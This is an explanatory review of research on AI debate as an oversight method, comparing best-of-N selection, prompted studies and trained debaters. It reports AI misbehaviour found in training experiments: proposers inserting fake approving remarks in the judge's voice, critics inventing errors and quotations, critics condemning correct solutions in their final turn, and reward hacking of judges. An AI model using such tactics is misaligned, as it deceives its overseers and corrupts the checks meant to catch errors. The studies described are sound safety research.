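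The consultancy result is less secure. Julian Michael, who worked on a later training experiment, said in a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that trusting will lose accuracy as soon as dishonest consultants improve. Michael's group used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges still became more accurate as debaters improved, so in this case selection had correctly predicted the direction of the training result.

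Even if judge accuracy rises with debater skill, that may reveal little about debate itself. In preliminary work, NYU's Alignment Research Group varied debaters' skill through the choice of model, fine-tuning and best-of-N selection. Judge accuracy rose with skill, but it rose just as well in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features. On a reading task, a more skilful arguer may find better quotations whether or not it faces an opponent.

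### A weaker effect on other tasks

The reading task depends heavily on quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, the judge became less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in 2024, with 128 questions each and about five million model calls in total. On three tasks, only the debaters could read an accompanying article. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, judges and debaters had the same information. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

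When the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When there was nothing to hide, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with a debate than without one.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate after reading a debate than when it simply answered the question.

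Their main experiments used best-of-4 selection, which made the debaters more persuasive. But judge accuracy did not fall substantially when they used a single sample instead. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate training, since best-of-N selection is meant to stand in for training.

This is very weak evidence because the selection was weak. Best-of-4 selection can change a model's output distribution by at most 0.64 nats, about a third of the limit for best-of-16. The debater model also chose the arguments instead of the judge, and may have picked ones that did not persuade the judge. Training that rewarded debaters based on the judge's verdicts would not have this mismatch.

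The judges' mistakes suggest another explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-task debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made the logical error itself. Often the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Selecting a better argument doesn't help much if the judge can't follow the one it has. In the reading experiment, by contrast, human judges most often went wrong because the debater with the correct answer argued badly, which selection or training could fix.

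Newer models do better on such tasks. In 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported gains on code, logic and mathematics for several pairings of a strong debater with a somewhat weaker judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In the pairings that failed, the judge either summarised the critic's points without checking them or made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Adding rebuttals did not improve the results. A reader objected that the set-up was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate, and asked for proper self-play training. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and partly cooperative versions under optimisation pressure, though this might be expensive.

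### Selecting for both players

Both 2024 studies assigned the answers in their main experiments, so neither measured whether selection made the debater's own answers more accurate. Arcadia Alignment let the proposer write its own solution and measured how often the selected solution was correct.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged every exchange for about $3 more. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The team used the probability it gave to "yes" as the proposer's chance of winning, then applied nested selection, mostly best-of-10.

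The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs). A computer can check the answers to all of them. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

The researchers first selected solutions on the judge's opinion alone, with no critic. On the grid puzzles, this raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often as selection grew stronger but was correct less often, because the solutions that looked best to the judge were disproportionately wrong.

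Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and theorem-proving tasks. The proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose. A rebuttal round then raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles. On theorem proving, the rebuttal round lowered accuracy, and the proposer won more often.

On the first two task sets, debate did better than giving the proposer as many additional thinking tokens (pieces of words) as the longest debate had used, so extra text alone did not explain the gains. On theorem proving, the extra tokens helped more than debate did. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time.

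The most surprising result for self-play was that replacing an ordinary critique with the most damaging of ten made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. Optimising the rebuttals also had almost no effect. An instructed critic seemed to be enough, at least on these questions, which does not fit well with training experiments in which the critic's learning matters.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Under best-of-10 selection, the estimate for each solution depends mainly on a few critiques. The team measured the uncertainty by resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, which showed that even the most promising improvement, on programming with rebuttals, could have been noise. On some tasks, the proposer was already close to the highest accuracy it could reach, so a better critic could add little. Arcadia Alignment concluded that the results did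 not settle whether optimising the critic was useful, unnecessary or harmful.

### Many critiques or the harshest one

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separates two benefits of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over all of them gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism, and having more samples makes it easier to find the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing the most damaging critique had very little, except on programming problems with both a critique and a rebuttal.

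A made-up example shows how averaging could matter so much. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.5, and each solution's scores vary with the critique, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each solution faces one random critique, the wrong one scores higher 36% of the time. If each faces 50 and the researchers average the scores, that falls to 0.6%, even though the critic is no better at debating.

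Choosing the harshest of ten critiques lowers both solutions' scores by about 0.31 on average, to 0.29 and 0.19. The gap between them is still 0.1, so the harsher critiques make the solutions no easier to tell apart. Selection helps only if wrong solutions have worse weaknesses than correct ones and the critic can find them.

The programming results fit this account. Selecting stronger critiques improved proposer accuracy on five of the ten problems, where the stronger critiques tended to contain a calculated counterexample. On another problem, the critic could not calculate a counterexample even with best-of-10 selection, so stronger selection could only favour critiques that sounded more damaging, and accuracy fell.

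The comment also changes what counts as an unoptimised critic. In Arcadia Alignment's main comparison, the unoptimised critic's score was already averaged over 50 critiques per solution, whereas a training run might generate only one. Such a run would also average out noise, because similar solutions receive rewards over many steps, but it would do so more slowly. The finding that optimisation adds nothing therefore applies to a well-averaged score, and one critique from an untrained critic might be a much poorer guide.

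### Evidence from reward models

Arcadia Alignment based its argument that selection predicts training on an experiment that did not involve debate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises an imperfect score. The score came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

Asking people to check every result would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" scores. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the smaller models' scores, using both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Finally,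 they used the large reward model to check whether the outputs had really improved.

With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

Selection: true score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β describes the damage from over-optimisation, and each method has its own values for both. The team chose the selection formula using results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

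The selection formula also shows that a small N can mislead. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. At N = 10 the score is 0.90 and still rising, so a researcher who stopped there would see only improvement.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes comparisons between selection and training as valid in some contexts and notes that the divergence of both can be measured. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than selection to achieve the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence was a poor way to compare how much optimisation the two methods had done.

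The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the score being optimised. Arcadia Alignment inferred that training follows a similar curve to selection but goes further. In debate, the corresponding curve would plot proposer accuracy against win rate. The team expected that the slope of this curve, rather than its height, might carry over to training.

The curves were similar but not identical. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the optimised score than selection to achieve the same true gain, but it later reached a higher peak. If debate behaved the same way, estimates based on selection would be too high for the early stages of training and too low for its best result.

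Later work has extended the single-player result in several directions:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the case in which selection alone lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising.
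- *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a related problem in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

The most direct update to earlier work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, to define the true score, and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. It compared best-of-N selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights outputs exponentially according to their reward. Under both methods, the best achievable true score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained about 99% of the variation under each method.

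The idealised method did not train a language model. For each of 128 prompts, it reweighted the same 8,192 responses that Aouad and colleagues had sampled for selection, so neither method could find a response outside that pool. They left policy training to future work. Their result shows that two ways of reweighting a fixed sample behave alike, which is a narrower claim than that selection behaves like training.

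### From one player to two

All these experiments optimise against a fixed score. In debate, the proposer's score also depends on the critic, so the same win rate can correspond to different levels of accuracy. A proposer might win 60% of its debates because it is usually right and faces a strong critic, or because it bluffs well against a weak one. Arcadia Alignment's results therefore form a surface rather than a curve, with one accuracy for each combination of proposer and critic selection. Researchers who use selection can choose any path across that surface. In self-play, the players' relative learning speeds determine the path, and training may produce arguments that selection did not cover. The team acknowledged that the correspondence with Gao and colleagues' result is subtle when there are two players.

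Gao and colleagues considered a score that changes during training, where developers periodically collect new human feedback and train a new reward model on it. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of optimisation into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final true score. Each new reward model adds information about what people want, whereas a learning critic learns only which attacks persuade the existing judge. The critic therefore protects the proposer from over-optimisation only if true criticisms are the persuasive ones.

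They also excluded deliberate manipulation of the score, the behaviour that matters most in debate. Their models were not capable enough to do it, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. Debaters are far more capable than the language models of 2022. Their task is to influence the judge, and researchers explicitly instruct them to win.

The single-player work therefore supports part of the case for selection. If the best of ten solutions already exploits the judge, trainers have good reason to expect that a proposer trained against the same judge will exploit it too, because the incentive is the same. Finding no exploitation under selection is much weaker evidence that training will produce none, even with one player.

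### Limits of the experiment

Arcadia Alignment acknowledged most of these gaps. The team also warned that reinforcement learning might favour "universal judge-hacking" behaviours, which selection on single questions would miss. It planned to compare its measure with full training runs.

The proposer may also not have been selected strongly enough for a stronger critic to matter. With an ordinary critic, proposer accuracy was mostly still rising at the strongest selection tested. A better critic might become valuable only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one. Testing this by sampling would be expensive, since larger values of N need larger pools to keep the estimates stable. Longer debates would cost even more. One more round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would take about a million calls per question, or about $10,000 at the same price per call.

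The scores had to be fine-grained and take little compute, which also restricted the choice of judge. The team read the score from the probability of a single word, whereas a realistic training run would probably let the judge reason first. They tried a reasoning judge on the programming problems, with eight verdicts per debate. The results changed little, except that the proposer became more accurate when there was no critic.

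A more serious restriction on the debaters was that the team turned off Sonnet 4.6's hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic had to start writing its critique before it had worked out what was wrong. It would often list several supposed flaws, reject them, and only then find a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust it. Choosing among 50 such critiques cannot let the critic reason before writing, and a critic that did so might have made optimisation look more useful.

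## The view that prompted studies understate the safety of trained debate

A model that nobody has rewarded for winning debates may be bad at them. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic, and found that the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. A prompted study can only measure the critic as it was before this training. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate's main benefit emerges during training, which would mean that prompted studies make debate look less safe than it is.

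Experiments with people also suggest that debating skill matters. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories that the judges had not read. The judges did significantly better after these debates than after consultancy. According to Kenton and colleagues, the same research found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated.

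Results with prompted models vary widely. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. They tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and grid puzzles. In the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference.

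If training makes critics better at finding errors, debate could help in pairs where it now has no effect. But five pairs are too few to establish the rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A better critic also would not help a judge that repeats criticisms without checking them.

### A benefit that only appears during training

A critic that hardly affects the judge's verdicts at first can still change what training produces. Suppose a proposer works out 99% of its solutions properly and bluffs in the other 1%. Proper solutions are correct 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 64% of them. Bluffs are correct 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 75% of them. Now add a critic that exposes some of the bluffs, so that the judge accepts 55% of them, but doesn't change the verdicts on proper solutions.

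A prompted study would find that the critic has almost no effect, because it changes the verdict on only 0.2% of all solutions. But without the critic, bluffing earns more reward than solving the problem, so training makes bluffs more common and proposer accuracy falls towards 40%. Adding the critic makes solving the problem more rewarding than bluffing, so training eliminates the bluffs.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on debate. It distinguishes designing a training process that teaches a model to give correct answers from checking that a trained model gives them. It argues that researchers have neglected the training process and that learning should be at the centre of the subject.

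In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues gave another reason to train debaters. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try their hardest to win, and two already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge. Debate training starts with a model that is not yet misaligned enough to do this, and rewards each side for beating the other. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest training models to debate before using debates to monitor them.

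### Early attempts to train debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described one of the first attempts. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to a question about a passage that the judge could not read. Each copy wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's, because models in earlier work at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

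Radhakrishnan tried best-of-N selection before any training, using the judge's confidence as the score. The debaters' Elo ratings rose reliably as N increased, so the project went on to reinforcement learning. The judge gave each answer a numerical score, and each debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score. Fifty training steps raised the debaters' ratings, and applying best-of-N selection to the trained model raised them further, so training had not yet made selection redundant.

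Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. Later papers describe the result less favourably. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael wrote in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this earlier work had not shown that training debaters significantly increased judge accuracy.

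Both accounts are accurate. The 4.6-point rise comes from comparing judges at different stages of training, with each judge's results averaged over debaters of every strength, so it mostly reflects a better judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between judge accuracy and the debaters' ratings, and thought the models' limited ability was a more likely cause than a flaw in debate. But the debaters could not read each other's arguments, so the experiment could not show whether training produces better critics.

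Arnesen and colleagues got a clearer result in 2024. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned to give well-calibrated probabilities, and they kept it fixed while training the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, and again argued for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge could not see. Each debater gave two speeches and could use the second to reply to the opponent's first.

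Their starting model had already learned from selected arguments. They first fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches, of which 2,010 came from GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. They then trained it on debates against itself:

1. One debater writes two versions of its first speech. For each version, the debate continues and the debater writes two versions of its second speech, which gives four complete debates.
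2. The judge reads all four and reports its confidence in that debater's answer. Each speech's score is the average confidence over the debates that contain it.
3. The training algorithm, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

The adjustment depends on the gap between the scores. If two speeches score 0.7 and 0.5, the algorithm's target preference for the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−7 × 0.2)), or about 80%. With the settings Arnesen and colleagues used, reaching that target means multiplying the odds of the better speech over the worse one by about 16. Picking the better of two samples can at most double a speech's probability.

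This method lies between selection and full reinforcement learning. The judge chooses between two samples from the current model, as in best-of-2 selection, but each choice changes the model's weights and so can affect speeches on other questions. Arnesen and colleagues also ran the procedure twice, drawing 7,512 pairs from the fine-tuned model and then another 7,512 from the improved model. The second batch could contain arguments that the fine-tuned model would hardly ever have written. Full reinforcement learning draws new samples after every update, often hundreds of times, which gives rare arguments many more chances to appear and become common.

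Training raised the model's win rate in debates against other saved versions from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the starting ones, and its accuracy rose on both easier and harder questions. Consultants trained in a similar way also persuaded the judge more often, but did not make it more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence. Their tactics also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. The correlation between the debaters' win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned more than the quirks of one judge, although two models from the same company may share weaknesses.

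However, the debaters' criticisms of each other seem to have made little difference. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, averaging over all the saved versions.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
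| A debate | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, but 7 of those points came from giving the judge a case for each answer. Verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech and neither debater could reply to the other. The experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that debate becomes safer because trained critics expose more errors. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that an opponent may help in another way, by discouraging debaters from learning superficial tricks during training.

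Because the debaters were assigned their answers, the experiment could only measure the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called this a gap in the evidence, since the aim is to make the trained model itself more accurate. Michael expected competitive results to require as much investment as developers now put into training models on human feedback.

### Training a proposer and critic together

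In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment that measured proposer accuracy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the true answers to measure progress, but not to reward the debaters. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The stronger model started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training.

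The model played both proposer and critic, reasoning privately before each turn. It received a reward of *r* as proposer and 1 − *r* as critic. In their post, Kenton and colleagues explained that users would see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic did not have to be honest. They compared the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt.

They also trained a proposer without a critic, using the same judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to add comments that approved its own solution, written as if by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

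In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. Nine letters arrive during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always came next. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some older letters before it arrives. The proposer also made up remarks from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

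The judge's agreement with the truth lasted much longer with a critic. Proposer accuracy rose more slowly, but it peaked higher and stayed near that peak as training continued.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak may matter more in practice, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

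Late in training, the critic mostly pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, or quibbled about the wording of the problem. On one minimisation problem, the proposer took its answer from the edge of a range it had calculated. The critic objected that no numbers satisfying the conditions could reach that edge, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. On another problem, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

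Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce judge hacking without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Both seemed to make the judge's task easier, but both did worse than ordinary single-player training.

To check whether the critic could have improved further, the researchers then froze the proposer and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The researchers suggested that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. A trained critic may therefore find an error and still fail to convince the judge. Because training the critic doesn't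 improve the judge, this limits how much prompted studies could be understating the safety of trained debate.

### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

An extra round of debate helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. A proposer trained without a critic hacked this weaker judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With that reply, proposer accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge after a single critique.

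Yet the debates were poor. The critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues called the better judgments a tentative positive sign, but said that neither side had behaved as they had hoped.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference in prompted debates, and they left it to others to test whether rebuttals help in training. The result with the weakened judge suggests that rebuttals can help in training even when they add nothing in a prompted study. But with the normal judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from rebuttals in training either, so the strength of the judge may explain the difference.

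Training also overrode the researchers' instructions to the models. In one experiment, they told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, although it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training, it had reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate. As in the main experiment, however, the critic made the judge harder to hack.

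With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead. It often invented errors, and training did not stop it from doing so. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer still reached roughly its usual peak accuracy. The critic's false claims mattered less because the proposer could still win more often by solving the problem than by following its instructions.

In most runs, the researchers told the critic that its main duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. After training, it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. A prompted study measures how a critic follows its instructions, and here training had largely erased the effect of those instructions. But if training also erases the effect of instructions to be honest, prompted studies could overstate the safety of trained debate as well as understate it.

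The researchers acknowledged that this was a fairly mild test. A model told to mislead for one experiment may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive in earlier training.

### The word limit

All the main debate runs limited the length of the critique. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer attacks, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues reported that proposer accuracy collapsed in these runs.

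They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. This is useful in one sense, because it forces the proposer to make its case very clearly. But if the critic wins almost every time, the proposer gets nearly the same reward for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so it has little to learn from.

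The results were similar with all three limits, so the benefit did not depend on one exact setting. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A limit can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. For a long proof or a large computer program, 150 words may not be enough to identify an error and show why it matters.

Researchers don't need to know the true answers to notice that a critic is winning almost every debate, and they can then tighten the limit. It is harder to tell whether the critic deserves to win, because if the proposer is usually wrong on a task, a high win rate for the critic might mean debate is working properly.

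### How strong the evidence is

The experiment shows that a critic can protect a trained proposer from judge hacking, but the gain in peak accuracy was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues compared three runs without a critic to four debate runs. They pooled the debate runs even though three had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt. Only one run used true answers, so the estimate that debate closed 45% of the gap is uncertain. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because it treated several answers to the same question as independent.

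Debate's slower training could also explain part of its apparent resistance to judge hacking, because it may only delay the hacking. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. By a crude count, the proposer received an eighth as much training per step. If a proposer without a critic started to lose accuracy after 10% of its run, one that learned at an eighth of the speed would not start until 80%. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the slower rate.

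A delay probably doesn't explain the whole result. With debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the run and held, whereas without a critic it fell soon after its peak. The judge also stayed reliable while both players had time to keep adapting, although matches between saved versions suggest the players had mostly stopped improving by then. A run without a critic, at the same learning rate and with the same number of updates to the proposer's solutions, would settle the question.

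It is also unclear how well the result carries over from mathematics to other tasks. A judge can check an algebraic step but may have no comparable way to check a claim that a research plan is promising or an essay is well written. The study also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate mainly on tasks without checkable answers, and they called its performance there the most critical open question.

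### Could selection have predicted the result?

Researchers could have predicted the general pattern from selection, without training. Arcadia Alignment had already found judge hacking on programming problems when it selected solutions without a critic, and less when it used one.

But selection would probably not have shown how common the hacking became. If the starting model had written approving comments in the judge's voice in one solution in 1,000, best-of-50 selection could have raised that rate to at most 5%. Training made such comments almost universal. A researcher reading the selected solutions might have noticed the trick, but would have had little reason to expect it in nearly every answer.

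The two-point gain in peak accuracy would have been even harder to predict. At accuracies of around 74%, a difference of 2.1 points reaches twice its standard error only when each method is tested on about 3,500 separate questions, and Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used 28. Best-of-N selection also has no equivalent of continued training, so it can't show whether accuracy will stay at its peak.

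Best-of-N selection would have revealed only part of the critic's takeover. If the judge preferred longer critiques, a researcher sampling many of them would have seen that the longer ones lowered the proposer's score more. But suppose the lengths of the starting model's critiques were normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The longest of 50 critiques would average only about 312 words. Selection would not have produced the much longer critiques that a critic might learn to write once training rewarded them.

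## The view that prompted studies overstate the safety of trained debate

Developers usually tune language models to be honest before they debate. A prompted critic that finds nothing wrong with a solution may admit it, even though this loses the debate. Debate training rewards the critic only for winning, which can remove this habit. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their critic, which rarely conceded by the end of training. If prompted debaters are honest because of their earlier training rather than the rules of debate, prompted studies make trained debate look safer than it is. Khan and colleagues had this doubt about their own results, since their models had "a propensity for honesty" and debate might not work as well with deceptive ones.

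Suppose a critic faces only correct solutions. The judge rejects 5% of them when the critic concedes and 35% when the critic invents an objection. Best-of-10 selection picks an invented objection whenever the sample contains one, and training makes the critic invent one every time. The table shows how often the judge would reject a correct solution.

| How often the untrained critic invents an objection | Single sample | Best-of-10 selection | After training |
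|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 34% | 35% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 35% |

Best-of-N selection reveals nearly all of the danger when the critic invents objections fairly often, but very little when the critic is almost always honest. Making a model more honest before the experiment would therefore make the results more reassuring, even if debate training later produced the same dishonest critic. A real critic would probably also learn which invented objections the judge believes, and that would raise the values in the last column.

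### Instructed, selected and learned deception

A false argument is *instructed* when researchers ask a model to make it. For example, they might tell a critic to argue that 466 is the wrong answer to a problem about multiples when it is the right one. Most debates with assigned sides contain instructed false arguments, and a model tuned for honesty may argue them badly.

A misleading argument can also result from selection, like the miscalculated counterexample that best-of-N selection favoured in the experiment by Arcadia Alignment. The model could have produced it without aiming to mislead the judge, and selecting it did not change how honest the model was.

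Deception is *learned* when training makes misleading arguments habitual. The critic then attacks correct solutions without being told to, even on questions it was not trained on. This does not require an intention to deceive, because reward can make confident false objections more common whether or not the model internally represents them as false.

A prompted study with assigned sides can show that a judge detects falsehoods that debaters were told to defend. It is much weaker evidence that the judge would detect misleading arguments from debaters that had learned to exploit its weaknesses over thousands of training debates.

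### A critic that learned to attack correct answers

In 2026, Lennie Wells and colleagues trained debaters on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics questions. Kenton and colleagues discuss this work alongside their own. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the two-turn game, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the four-turn game, the proposer then replied and the critic made a final statement. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

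For comparison, one proposer was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the true answers. All the proposers became more accurate on problems held back from training. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on the true answers. The runs differed little when the judge was Qwen itself, which could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

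In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, however, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that it was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the four-turn form, the critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution seemed correct, then declare it wrong in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

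Wells and colleagues tested the game on prompted debaters before training. They adjusted the instructions until the debates looked sensible and the proposer's reward closely tracked its accuracy. The instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, although the researchers did not test its effect. The game therefore did well in the kind of test a prompted study provides, but the critic still learned to mislead the judge during training.

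They blamed two features of the rules. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, with no separate reward for honest criticism, and it always spoke last. They expected other models to behave similarly under the same rules, including on other tasks. They distinguish a training run's starting point, including its prompts and initial weights, from its rules. They suspect that the effect of the starting point may fade as training continues, in which case an honest starting point would offer little lasting protection.

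### Why the proposer still improved

The proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. For each question, the algorithm ran eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one, so training depended only on the differences in reward between its solutions.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones early in training, but only 20% and 5% later. Correct solutions still earn above-average rewards, but the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15. With one verdict per debate, the gap now takes about 37 debates on correct solutions and 37 on wrong ones to reach twice its standard error, instead of 6 of each.

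Wells and colleagues warned against reading too much into the gain in accuracy. They presented results from only one random seed, although they said these were consistent with their other experiments. They had also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for training without an opponent, which may account for some of debate's advantage. They couldn't tell whether training the critic had helped the proposer at all, because they hadn't done a run with a frozen critic.

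Kenton and colleagues also argued that Qwen had already largely mastered these problems, both as proposer and as judge, and that Wells and colleagues had handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems may encourage dishonest criticism. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real errors can rarely win more than 10% of its debates, so it has a strong incentive to invent errors. Honest criticism would win more often on harder problems.

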